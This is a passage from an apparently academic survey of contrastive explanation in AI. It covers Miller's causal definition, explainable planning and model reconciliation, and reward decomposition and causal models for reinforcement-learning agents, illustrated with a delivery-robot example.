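Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. The first half is what X actually was, and the second is what it would be in a case where the foil happened. The pair is a contrastive cause of the fact rather than the foil if it meets five conditions:

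1. X = x is at least a partial cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not happen.
3. In some imagined situation that the model allows, X = y is at least a partial cause of the foil.
4. The two halves have no values in common.
5. X is as large as it can be, so adding another variable would break one of the other conditions.

The fourth condition formalizes Lipton's Difference Condition. The third deals with his problem of questions that have only one actual case, because the missing second case can come from the model.

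His example is a program that classifies small animals by their features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The program outputs "Unknown" for anything that matches no row. Suppose it classifies an image as a bee. All five features are actual causes of this, because changing any one of them would change the output. But if somebody asks why the output was "bee" rather than "fly", the answer leaves out the legs and eyes, because a fly also has six legs and five compound eyes. It includes only the two pairs that differ, ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four wings, two wings⟩.

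The foil has reduced five causes to two, and an explainer may need only one of them. Somebody who knew only the number of wings could correctly answer that the animal has four wings instead of two, without knowing everything that makes it a bee. This supports Lipton's claim that a contrast can be easier to explain than a plain fact.

### The robot as a causal model

The same steps work for the delivery robot. Let B be the battery level, from 3 to 6, and let an equation set the robot's action to whichever option has the higher value. The fact to be explained is that the robot charged at level 3, and the foil is that it delivered at once.

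B = 3 is an actual cause of charging, because at level 6 the robot would have delivered at once. The foil, delivering at once, is false because the robot didn't do it. If B were 6, delivering at once would be worth 9.4 and charging first would be worth 8, so B = 6 would be a cause of the foil. The contrastive cause is therefore ⟨B = 3, B = 6⟩, meaning that the battery was at level 3 and would have had to be at level 6. Levels 4 and 5 don't qualify, because the robot would also have charged at those levels.

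At level 5 the penalty for a breakdown also matters, so we can treat it as a second variable with the value 0 or 20. The definition now gives two pairs, ⟨B = 5, B = 6⟩ and ⟨penalty 20, penalty 0⟩. Either change alone would have made the robot deliver at once. In the bee example, both changes were necessary, because an animal with four wings and no stinger is classified as "Unknown". The pairs look the same in both cases, so a program that prints them should also show the user whether one change is enough or all are needed.

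Miller separates causes from explanations. Following Halpern and Pearl, he requires an explanation to contain something the questioner did not already know. A bystander who has read the robot's display already knows the battery level, so the explanation leaves it out and keeps the penalty. The basic definition assumes that the questioner knows all the equations and is unsure only about the values of the variables. Few bystanders know a robot's policy, so Miller adds a more general definition that lets an explanation include an equation, such as "below level 6, it charges".

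### "Rather than" and "but"

Some questions compare two things that actually happened, such as "Why did the robot charge today but deliver yesterday?" Miller gives these a separate definition. The first half of the pair must be at least a partial cause of today's event, and the second at least a partial cause of yesterday's. The halves must again differ, and X must be as large as possible. Yesterday's situation is on record, so the explainer doesn't have to imagine one in which the foil happened. If the battery was at level 6 yesterday and is at level 3 today, the answer is again ⟨B = 3, B = 6⟩.

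The question can also concern two versions of the same agent. If the battery was at level 3 on both days and an overnight update changed the policy, an explanation under this definition cites the old and new versions of the equations that differ. The definition also covers explanations of why a robot still does the same thing after an update. Miller notes that researchers in explainable AI had paid little attention to "but" questions, although a user whose robot behaves differently after an update will naturally ask one.

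The definition works less well when two things change at once. Suppose the penalty is a variable, and the update that introduced the penalty of 20 came on the night the battery fell from level 6 to level 5. The battery level meets the definition because level 5 was a cause of charging today and level 6 was a cause of delivering yesterday (at level 3 the robot would have charged). The penalty does not meet it, because the robot would have delivered yesterday with or without the penalty, so the penalty's absence was not a cause of that delivery.

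The definition therefore cites only the battery, although a battery at level 5 would not have made the robot charge yesterday. One of Miller's theorems implies that it would have, so the theorem fails in this case. Treating the penalty as part of the robot's equation instead of as a variable removes the problem, because the definition then also cites the change of equation. But it is uncomfortable that the answer depends on this choice.

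### What the definition assumes

The definition's most important assumption, which Miller states explicitly, is that the explainer already has a correct causal model. Kean's earlier formal account treated contrastive explanation as abduction, but in Miller's account the explainer knows the causal graph and only has to choose what to tell someone who doesn't.

The programmer of an expert system or a BDI agent can write that model down, but a learned policy needs the separate, more abstract model that Miller's survey recommends. Miller and others later built such models, called action influence models, for reinforcement-learning agents. In 2017, Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed a different approach for classifiers, which uses no causal graph and searches directly for a change in the input that alters the output.

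The modeller also decides which variables the model contains and which values they can take. If the cost of charging can vary, then "charging cost 2 rather than 10" also explains why the robot charged at level 3, since at a cost of 10 it would have delivered at once. If the modeller treats the cost as a constant, that explanation is unavailable. The foil must be possible in the model. No values of the variables in the delivery robot's model would make it fly, so the right answer to "why didn't it fly there?" is that it can't.

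A wrong model gives answers just as precise as a correct one. A modeller who left out the second robot's timer, for example, would get ⟨B = 3, B = 6⟩ as the cause of that robot's nine o'clock charge. Miller's other example, a planner, is an easier case because programmers have to write down what each action requires and achieves before any planner can work.

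## Planning agents from 2017: the machine's plan against the one the user expected

A program that explains plans can alter the planner's written description of its task, run the planner again and check what changes. Since 2017, researchers have used this method to show users how the plan they expected would have turned out, and to correct the mistaken beliefs that made them expect it.

### What a planner starts from

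A planning problem consists of the facts that hold at the start, a goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it and the goal holds at the end. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less. Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

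In a version of the delivery robot's task without randomness, the robot starts at the charger with a parcel and a battery at level 3. Its goal is to deliver the parcel.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| charge | robot at the charger | battery at level 6 | 2 |
| deliver | robot has the parcel, battery at level 4 or more | parcel delivered, battery falls by 4 | 0 |

The robot can't deliver immediately because the trip uses more charge than it has. The optimal plan is to charge and then deliver, at a cost of 2.

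Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, argued that planners are easier to explain than neural networks because such descriptions cover what an agent can do and leave the choice of actions to the planner. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott's maxim that these models should contain "axioms, not advice". A user can understand the description without knowing how the planner searches. They listed six questions that a planner should be able to answer:

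| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | a later action that this one makes possible, or a comparison with the action the user expected |
| Why didn't you do something else? | a flaw in a plan that uses the other action, or evidence that it is no better |
| Why is your plan cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine? | a comparison of both plans on the measure the user has named |
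| Why can't you do that? | an unmet precondition, or proof that the goal would become unreachable |
| Why do I need to replan now? | something the plan relied on that is no longer true |
| Why do I not need to replan? | the reason the plan still works despite what the user has seen |

The answer "Because it got me closer to the goal" is true of almost any action, so it doesn't explain why the planner chose a particular one. A useful answer may involve something much later in the plan. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The network needed this change for the evening peak, but would have been too heavily loaded by then to make it.

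For the second question, they proposed running the plan up to the point where the user would have acted differently, inserting the user's action and planning again from there. The planner may then undo the user's action and go back to its original plan. A rule against returning to the earlier state doesn't prevent this, because the planner can rejoin its old plan a few steps later. In that case, the explanation can at least show how much worse the detour makes the plan.

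### From a question to a second plan

*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) applied this approach to the first three questions. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) extended it to more kinds of question, after a study of what people ask. Fifteen people who did not work on planning watched animations of three plans, in which a family crossed a river, trucks and aeroplanes moved packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. They wrote down 168 questions, of which 157 were why-questions. Krarup and colleagues classed 151 of these as contrastive questions about decisions in the plan.

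That figure depends on reading foils into questions. In the largest group, with 75 questions, people asked why an action was in the plan "rather than not being used", the sort of addition Ruben called a pleonasm. Only 35 questions were about why the plan used one action rather than another that the user expected. But people clearly wanted to know about particular decisions, and the method needs only a foil that a planner can work with.

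It has five steps:

1. The user chooses a type of question and fills in the actions, for example "Why is action A not used in the plan?"
2. The program turns the foil into a constraint, here that the plan must include A.
3. It compiles the constraint into the planning problem, which means rewriting the problem so that only plans that meet the constraint can solve it.
4. The planner solves the new problem, and a separate program checks the new plan against the original problem.
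5. The user sees the two plans side by side, with their costs and the differences highlighted.

To force an action A into the plan, the program adds a new fact, "A has been done", as an effect of A and as part of the goal, so no plan without A can succeed. To keep A out, it adds "A has not been done" to the initial facts and the goal, and makes A delete that fact. Other constraints change the order of two actions or restrict an action to a certain period. The result is still a planning problem, so the planner needs no modification. The user can then ask about the new plan, and that question adds a further constraint.

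In an example from Krarup and colleagues, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, set up shelves and move two pallets. The original plan takes 20.003 units of time, and Jerry delivers both pallets. A user who sees Tom stop beside the second pallet might ask why Tom doesn't load it. When the program adds the constraint that Tom must load it, Tom delivers that pallet, but the plan takes 23.502 units. The user learns that Tom could do this, but the job would take about 3.5 units longer.

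If the user asks why the plan has one action rather than another at a particular point, the program keeps the plan up to that point, swaps the action and replans the rest, as Fox and colleagues suggested. Borgo and colleagues showed that the part it keeps may be inefficient, because the planner chose it to prepare for different actions. This can make the user's alternative look worse than it is.

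For 86 of the 840 randomly generated test questions, the planner failed to find a plan in the time allowed. The median extra planning time was under four seconds for every problem. Adding a constraint to one of the harder problems often led to a better plan than the original, because planners for such problems rarely guarantee the best plan. A user who suspects that a plan is poor may therefore be right. But a worse second plan doesn't prove that the user's idea was worse, since the planner may have missed a better way to carry it out.

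### What the comparison leaves out

In the original warehouse plan, Tom sets up both shelves and then drives on to another shelf, where it has nothing to do. If the user asks why, the program forbids that move and finds a plan that takes 23.502 instead of 20.003. Tom drives on because it would otherwise stand in Jerry's way. Krarup and colleagues explain this to their readers, but their program only highlights which actions changed, so users would have to work out the reason themselves. Miller had complained of the same gap in other programs.

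A planner can also satisfy a constraint without serving its purpose. If a user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the new plan makes Tom set it up and then carry on much as before, so the extra action achieves nothing. Krarup and colleagues wrote a stricter constraint that requires the action to contribute to the goal. The planner satisfied it by having Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and pick it up again, which lengthened the plan to 29.003.

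In a second study, 20 volunteers used the program to understand the warehouse plan. Ten saw the two plans compared with colours and costs, and ten saw them side by side without either. Median satisfaction with the explanations was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. Both groups could ask questions and get a new plan, so the result shows that people liked the colours and costs, but not that contrastive answers are better than other kinds or that anyone understood the plan better.

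The reported statistics also overstate the evidence. A t-value of 5.57 from 20 people would give a p-value more than a hundred times larger than the one reported, so the test seems to have treated each person's several ratings as independent. The participants' comments are more informative. One wanted to see "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided", and another would have liked an explanation written as a sentence.

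The method helps least when the plan the user expected is impossible. If somebody asks why the delivery robot charges its battery, the program forbids charging and the planner finds no plan. A user who thinks the trip uses 2 units of battery learns that delivering at once won't work, but not why. Krarup and colleagues leave explaining such failures to future work.

### Correcting the user's model

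That user's reasoning is sound, but it starts from a false belief. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, proposed explaining a plan by correcting such beliefs. They treat the user's understanding of the task as a second planning problem, which may differ from the planner's in its initial facts, goal or actions. Suppose the user is wrong about the cost of charging as well as the trip:

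| | Planner's model | User's model |
|---|---|---|
| Battery used by the trip | 4 | 2 |
| Cost of charging | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of delivering at once | impossible | 0 |
| Cost of charging, then delivering | 2 | 1 |

To the user, the robot's plan looks wasteful. More generally, let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the lowest cost of any plan in M. Chakraborti and colleagues see a need for explanation when the robot's plan is optimal in the planner's model, M₁, but not in the user's, M₂:

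C(π, M₁) = C\*(M₁), but C(π, M₂) > C\*(M₂)

An explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model, each of which makes it match the planner's more closely. The explanation must bring the plan closer to optimal in the user's model, and it is complete if the plan becomes optimal there.

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest complete set of corrections. For the delivery robot, it is "the trip uses 4 units". Once the user knows this, they can see that delivering immediately is impossible and the robot must charge first. The user still thinks that charging costs 1, but this error doesn't affect the choice. Correcting only the cost of charging would make the robot's plan look worse.

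The foil here is every other plan. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) notes that a user who asks "Why this plan?" is implicitly comparing it with all the alternatives, while one who asks "Why doesn't it include A?" is comparing it only with plans that include A. An explanation that makes the plan optimal in the user's model addresses all the alternatives at once, so a user with one particular foil in mind may hear more than they need.

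A minimally complete explanation can also stop working when the user learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers its body, so its plan is to pick up a block, tuck, move and put the block down. A user who thinks Fetch can move without tucking or crouching only needs to be told that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the user later learns that moving also requires crouching, they will think the plan is missing a step unless they know that tucking lowers the body.

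A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest complete explanation that no further correction can invalidate. For Fetch, this explanation is that moving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. It does not contain the minimally complete explanation, because it leaves out the requirement that the arm be tucked. However, a minimally monotonic explanation is never smaller than a minimally complete one.

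### Searching for the smallest correction

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the user's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. After each attempt, it solves the corrected planning problem to check whether the robot's plan is now optimal, and it stops at the first success. To save time, it first tries corrections that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan that currently looks best to the user. The delivery robot example has two single corrections to try, and the one about the trip makes the robot's plan optimal.

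The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the planner's model and puts the user's mistakes back in, looking for the largest set that leaves the plan optimal. If a set of mistakes makes the plan suboptimal, the program can skip every larger set that contains it. The explanation then corrects only the mistakes outside the largest set found. The delivery robot's user can safely be wrong about the cost of charging but not about the trip, so both searches give the same explanation.

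Each additional difference doubles the number of possible models, and checking a model means solving a planning problem. Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on artificial users, which they made by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the planner's actions. On one block-stacking problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with 3 differences but almost two hours with 10.

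The length of the explanations, relative to a full list of differences, depended on the task. In the main block-stacking test, two or three corrections out of ten were enough, but a logistics task needed four or five out of five. An approximate search replaces the test for optimality with checks that take less computation, but on two of the logistics problems it stopped after three corrections when five were necessary.

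### Do people explain plans this way?

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with people in a follow-up paper. In the first of two studies, 22 participants played a robot in a damaged building. They had to justify the robot's routes to a teammate with an out-of-date map by marking changes on that map. When asked only to show that the route was valid and optimal, most participants marked every difference. When also asked to give as little information as possible, most gave minimally complete explanations.

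Participants were more likely to call map corrections necessary than sufficient. Many added written comments, some of which compared the cost of the route with that of a particular alternative. This suggests people also want the kind of comparison Krarup and colleagues' program provides.

The second study put 27 people in the teammate's position. They saw the robot's route on 12 maps and judged whether it was the best one. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Participants who asked for one usually judged correctly. The study shows that people can use corrections to judge a plan. It doesn't show that corrections work better than other explanations, because no group received a different kind of help, such as a list of costs.

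A robot can also reduce the need to explain by choosing the route that looks best on the user's map. In the study, these routes had an average plan cost of 16. The robot's own best routes averaged 5.5 but needed 2.5 corrections each. People still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the robot chose the route that looked best on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to their scoring, which encouraged cautious play, and to the effort of checking a route oneself.

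### When nobody knows what the user believes

The researchers knew what the participants believed about the building because they had supplied the map. A robot in an office doesn't have this information about the people around it. The 2017 paper assumes that the planner has the user's model, written in the same language as its own. This is a serious limitation, because an explanation based on the wrong beliefs may correct a mistake the user never made. Hilton's advice to consider what the asker already knows is hard to follow without a way to find that out.

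One option is to learn from people's reactions. Krarup and colleagues report that Kulkarni and colleagues asked people to label the actions in robots' plans as understandable or not, then used the labels to train a program to predict which plans people would understand. That may help a robot choose less puzzling plans. But if people find a detour odd, their labels don't identify which belief makes it seem odd, so the robot still lacks the information it needs to correct that belief.

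The user's question is better evidence of what they believe. Anyone who asks why the delivery robot didn't deliver at once presumably thinks it had enough power. They may think the trip uses only 2 units, or they may know it uses 4 but think the battery was at level 6. In 2018, Sreedharan proposed explanations that work for a whole set of possible user models. In this example, "the battery is at level 3 and the trip uses 4" corrects either mistake, although it also tells each user one thing they already knew.

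In a 2018 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues also considered users who leave things out. They treated the user's model as a simplified version of the planner's, at an unknown level of detail, and searched for the smallest set of missing details that would rule out the user's foil. Somebody who never thinks about the battery, for example, will see nothing wrong with delivering at once. The explanation has to mention the battery but can leave out the rest of the robot's workings. This case differs from that of a user with the wrong figure for the trip, whose model already includes the battery.

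A 2019 method by Sreedharan and colleagues uses simplified models to explain why no plan exists. As Krarup and colleagues describe it, the program simplifies the problem until the planner can solve it, then looks for landmarks, which are facts that every solution must make true at some point. It then names a landmark that cannot be achieved in a more detailed version of the problem. For example, a user who forbids the delivery robot from charging could learn that it would never reach the office, which is more helpful than "no plan found".

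Krarup and colleagues avoid guessing at the user's beliefs by letting the user ask one question after another. The user needs to know the planner's names for actions and objects, and the program can't determine why the user stops asking. The user may have understood the plan, settled for one of the alternatives, or decided that the planner is wrong.

### Language models as translators

Most people would rather type a question in their own words than write it in PDDL or choose it from a list of templates. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate between the user and a planning system. One language model identifies the type of question and turns its topic into a goal in temporal logic, which can express conditions on a whole plan. For example, "never bring kids shopping" becomes a formula that holds only if the children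 are never in the shop. A solver computes the answer, and a language model puts it into words.

The answers concern conflicts between goals. A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists for any smaller part of it. A minimal correction set is a smallest set of goals to give up so that a plan can achieve the rest. In Fouilhé and colleagues' example, a parent wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but the evening is too short for both dinner and the match. If the current plan includes the match, the answer to "How can I find time to cook dinner?" is that the parent would need to cancel the match.

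The same method gives a better answer about the delivery robot than a failed search does. If the user asks why it can't go straight to the office, the system can treat "never charge" as a goal. The planner can satisfy "never charge" and "deliver the parcel" separately but not together, so the user learns that these two goals conflict. The user still doesn't learn that the trip uses 4 units, because the system would need something like model reconciliation to explain that.

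With free text, users in a pilot study often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range of them, so Fouilhé and colleagues added a language model that suggests questions. They then compared the whole system with a template-based interface, looking at what lay participants thought of it and whether it helped them with a planning task.

Other researchers use a language model only to word the explanation. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), an algorithm collects the differences between two robot plans at one of three levels of detail, and the language model turns them into an explanation. This avoids errors in translating the user's question, but it doesn't let the user ask more freely.

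Those errors could be common. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems and tested four reasoning models, which either wrote the plan themselves or translated the problem into a formal language for a solver. The constraints consistently halved performance. Newer models may do better, and translating a whole problem is harder than matching a short question to a known type. But a solver can't detect a mistranslation. If the system took "Why didn't it go straight there?" as a question about the route through the building, the user could get a correct answer about corridors and still not know why the robot had charged its battery.

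## Reinforcement learning from 2018: the chosen action against the rejected one

A planner can answer a question about a foil by changing its written description of the task and planning again. Many reinforcement-learning agents have no such description. A model-free agent learns how much reward to expect from each action, but not how its actions change the world. If somebody asks why it didn't do something else, it can directly give only the reward it expects from each of the two actions.

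### Why 8 against 1 is not an answer

At battery level 3, the delivery robot assigns a value of 8 to charging first and 1 to delivering at once. It picks the action with the higher value, so these numbers explain why it charges. But a bystander who knows this rule could already tell, from seeing the robot charge, that charging had the higher value.

The same two numbers could come from a different building, where the battery never fails but a parcel delivered before anyone is at the desk earns only 1. Charging still reduces the reward by 2 and takes long enough for someone to arrive, so charging first is still worth 8. Getting parcels delivered sooner would require a bigger battery in the first building and someone at the desk earlier in the second.

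During training, Q-learning combines all rewards into one running estimate, so nobody can tell afterwards how much of the estimate came from deliveries and how much from breakdowns.

### Simulating what the user had in mind

One way to recover the missing information is to look ahead from both actions. An early proposal came from van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. The user asks why it moves up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. This foil is a whole course of action, so the program first has to build a policy that follows it:

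1. It gives a bonus to the actions the user named and learns a separate set of action values, Q_I, from these bonuses.
2. It adds them to the agent's own action values, Q, to get Q_f(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_I(s, a). The foil policy chooses actions by Q_f.
3. It simulates the agent's policy and the foil policy from the current state for a fixed number of steps.
4. Classifiers translate the simulated states and actions into terms such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest".
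5. It reports the consequences that occur under the agent's policy but not under the foil policy, or all those that occur under only one of them.

The third step needs a model of what each action does. If nobody has written one, the program can train one alongside the agent.

The bonus shrinks as the simulation moves away from the current state, so the foil policy follows the user's suggestion at first and then gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour. Van der Waa and colleagues preferred this to forcing the agent through the user's exact steps, so that the simulation would show how the agent itself would act on the suggestion.

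For the foil policy to deliver at once from level 3, the bonus has to be more than 7, the gap between the two action values. The published formula does not guarantee that:

R_I(sᵢ, a_f) = (γ_f / γ) · w · [R(sᵢ, a_f) − R(sᵢ, a)] · (1 + ε)

Here a_f is the user's action and a is the agent's, in simulated state sᵢ. The weight w falls from 1 towards 0 with distance from the current state, γ_f is a discount rate for the bonuses, and ε sets how strongly the foil policy favours a_f. The square bracket contains the difference in immediate rewards, R, although the gap is between action values. Delivering at once brings an average reward of 1 and charging brings −2, so with w at 1 and equal discount rates the bonus is 3(1 + ε). That exceeds 7 only if ε is more than 4/3. If the user's action had a lower immediate reward than the agent's, the bonus would be negative.

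Random environments cause another problem if the program follows only the most probable next state at each step. When the robot delivers at once from level 3, the most probable result is a successful trip, with probability 0.7. Both simulations would end with the parcel delivered, and the only difference would be the 2 spent on charging, which would make the robot's choice look pointless. The method also allows for a full chain of possible states with their probabilities, which is necessary in the robot's case.

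In a pilot study, 82 people saw pairs of example explanations for the grid and picked the more helpful one. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's strategy to those of a single action, and they liked plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best next move was usually obvious on such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped people understand the agent better. The preference for plenty of information also conflicts with one aim of using contrasts, keeping explanations short.

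The consequences come from the simulation, and a model-free agent doesn't use one when it chooses an action. Suppose again that the trip doubles in length and the robot sets off at level 6 as usual. An accurate simulation would predict that the robot may well break down, but that prediction can't be why it set off.

### A separate value for each type of reward

Another approach is to stop the rewards from merging in the first place. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed this in 2019, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. The designer divides the reward into types, and the agent learns an action value for each type c. The ordinary action value is their sum:

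Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

For the delivery robot at level 3, the parts look like this:

| Type of reward | Charging first | Delivering at once | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| delivery | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| time spent charging | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| breakdown | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| total | 8 | 1 | +7 |

The last column, without its total, is a reward difference explanation. It distinguishes this building from the one with the empty desk, where the breakdown row would be zero.

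Some agents have many more types of reward. An agent for the computer game Dota 2, for example, had over ten, including kills, deaths and net worth. To shorten the list, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts. Let Δ_c be the difference for type c, and let d be the total size of the negative differences. The first part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages:

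MSX⁺ = the smallest set M for which the sum of Δ_c over M is greater than d

If several sets are equally small, the program chooses the one with the largest sum. At level 3, d is 2. Both the 3 for delivery and the 6 for breakdowns are more than d on their own, so the program chooses breakdowns. At level 5, the differences are +1 for delivery, −2 for charging and +2 for breakdowns. The 2 for breakdowns only equals the 2 lost on charging, so the set has to include delivery as well.

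The second part, MSX⁻, explains why all of those advantages were necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size is greater than v, the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member. At level 3, MSX⁺ has only one member, so v is 0, and MSX⁻ contains the time spent charging. The full explanation is that the robot charged because avoiding a breakdown outweighed the time lost. Khan, Poupart and Black proposed a similar idea in 2009, but theirs was stricter and gave longer explanations.

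The 6 for breakdowns is sufficient to outweigh the cost, but the robot would have charged at level 3 even without the breakdown penalty, so someone who heard only about breakdowns could wrongly think the penalty was necessary. A program could avoid this by leaving out each type of reward in turn and checking whether the preferred action changes.

The explanation also leaves out the battery. The +3 and the +6 both come from the same 0.3 chance that the battery will run out, which the table splits into a lost delivery and a penalty.

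### Parts that have to describe the same future

The parts are only useful if they all describe what the agent will actually do. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture, learned the value of each type of reward independently, as if the agent would go on to maximise that type alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues show the problem with this in a small grid called Cliffworld. The agent stands directly below a treasure worth 15, but moves right into a wall and stays there until time runs out. Taking the treasure would end the episode. If the agent waits, its "gold" value is calculated as if it will later fetch gold, and its "treasure" value as if it will later fetch the treasure. Waiting therefore seems worth more than taking the treasure, although the agent never collects the gold or the treasure.

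In their own method, every type assumes the same next action, a⁺, which is the one with the highest total value in the next state s′. After each step, the agent moves Q_c(s, a) towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of type c it has just received. The researchers proved that when the agent keeps its estimates in a table, and under the standard conditions for Q-learning, every part converges to its correct value for the best policy. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but in Cliffworld the networks' values ended up very close to the correct ones.

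The researchers illustrated the method with case studies for experts. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent has to land a rocket, the designers add small "shaping" rewards during training, such as for getting closer to the landing pad. The decomposition showed that these rewards governed almost every decision, even near the ground, where one would expect the risk of crashing to matter most. It also showed that an agent had learned large positive values for penalties, which can only be negative. The researchers would probably have missed this error if they had looked only at the totals, and they traced it to the program that adjusted the network's weights.

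*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, later extended the idea to many actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate together, and used it to help design them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested reward bars on people without expertise in reinforcement learning.

There is a strong case that reward decomposition shows the agent's reasons, because the agent chooses its action by adding up these same numbers. But someone has to divide the reward into meaningful types before training. The numbers also show only what the agent expects to gain or lose, not what in the situation leads it to expect this.

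### A causal graph of StarCraft

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) aimed to supply that link between situation and reward. They extended structural causal models by attaching an action to each arrow. In the resulting action influence model, a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it.

Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. Part of its graph runs like this:

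- Building a supply depot increases the number of depots.
- Building barracks increases the number of barracks.
- Training marines increases the number of the agent's units, by an amount that depends on its depots and barracks.
- Attacking with those units destroys enemy units and buildings, which earns the reward.

To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. If the path is long, it keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards themselves. In this example, these are the number of depots, the number of units, and the enemy units and buildings destroyed.

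To answer "Why didn't you build barracks?", the program also needs a state in which building barracks would have been the best choice according to the model. It calculates this state from the equations, follows the arrows from both actions, and keeps the differences. In the published example, the agent has one depot and would need three before barracks became the better choice. The program answers that it is more desirable to build a depot, and so have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

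That answer leaves out the most useful part of the calculation, the contrast between one depot and three. The goal doesn't explain the choice either, because barracks also serve it. The goal fits both the fact and the foil, as "because she was hot" does in Miller's example of Elizabeth and the door.

The researchers drew the arrows by hand and let the program learn the equations from the agent's training experience. As a check, they used the equations to predict the agent's next action. Equations fitted by linear regression predicted it correctly 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated walking robot whose actions vary continuously.

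### Predictions, satisfaction and trust

They then ran a study with 120 people, divided evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five short clips of the agent playing. One group got no explanations, while the other three could ask the program "why" and "why not" questions. For one of these three groups, the program's answers named variables that the action was likely to increase. For the other two, the program used the causal graph to answer and displayed the relevant part of it, but only one of these groups also got extra detail about the agent's basic actions.

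Afterwards, people predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They scored 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one:

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| causal graph | 10.90 |
| causal graph with extra detail | 10.20 |
| relevant variables | 8.97 |
| none | 8.53 |

Participants given the simpler causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or relevant variables (p = 0.034), but participants given the detailed causal explanations did not. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the people who saw only the clips had learned very little, and even the best group was far from predicting the agent reliably.

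People also rated the causal explanations as more complete, more satisfying and closer to having enough detail than the relevant-variable explanations, but they didn't feel that they understood the agent significantly better. Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction to trust the agent, or that the agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". The second possibility is plausible, since a good explanation of a bad player should lower trust.

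### A good idea, or the agent's own choice?

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by the same team, points out that the equations describe the environment and not the agent's policy, so the answers show why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it. For the robot with the nine o'clock timer, a correct graph would show that charging makes a breakdown less likely, and a program would give this as the reason for charging, even though the robot charged because of the timer.

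The follow-up therefore adds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state, and trains it to copy the agent's choices. To explain an action, the program finds the tests that lead to it and keeps those whose variables also lie on the action's causal path. For a "why not" question, it moves the value in a test just past its boundary, until the tree predicts the other action. In one StarCraft example, it compares 3 barracks with 1.99. A game can't have 1.99 barracks, but a user could infer that the agent would have acted differently with one barracks instead of three.

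The researchers also collected 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about StarCraft agents. People often mentioned a later action that the current one makes possible, for example that an agent builds barracks to train soldiers. The new program predicts this later, or "distal", action with a second neural network and adds it to the explanation. For the delivery robot, the explanation might be that it charges because its battery is below level 6, so that it can then deliver.

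The tree predicted agents' actions better than the equations had. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, its accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 69.7% for the best set of equations. For the walking robot, its accuracy was only 68%, so for about one action in three the tree would have given reasons for something the agent didn't do. Even a correct prediction doesn't prove that the tree and the agent used the same reasons. For example, on mornings when the battery happens to be low at nine, a tree that tests the battery predicts the timer robot perfectly, even though the robot acts on the time.

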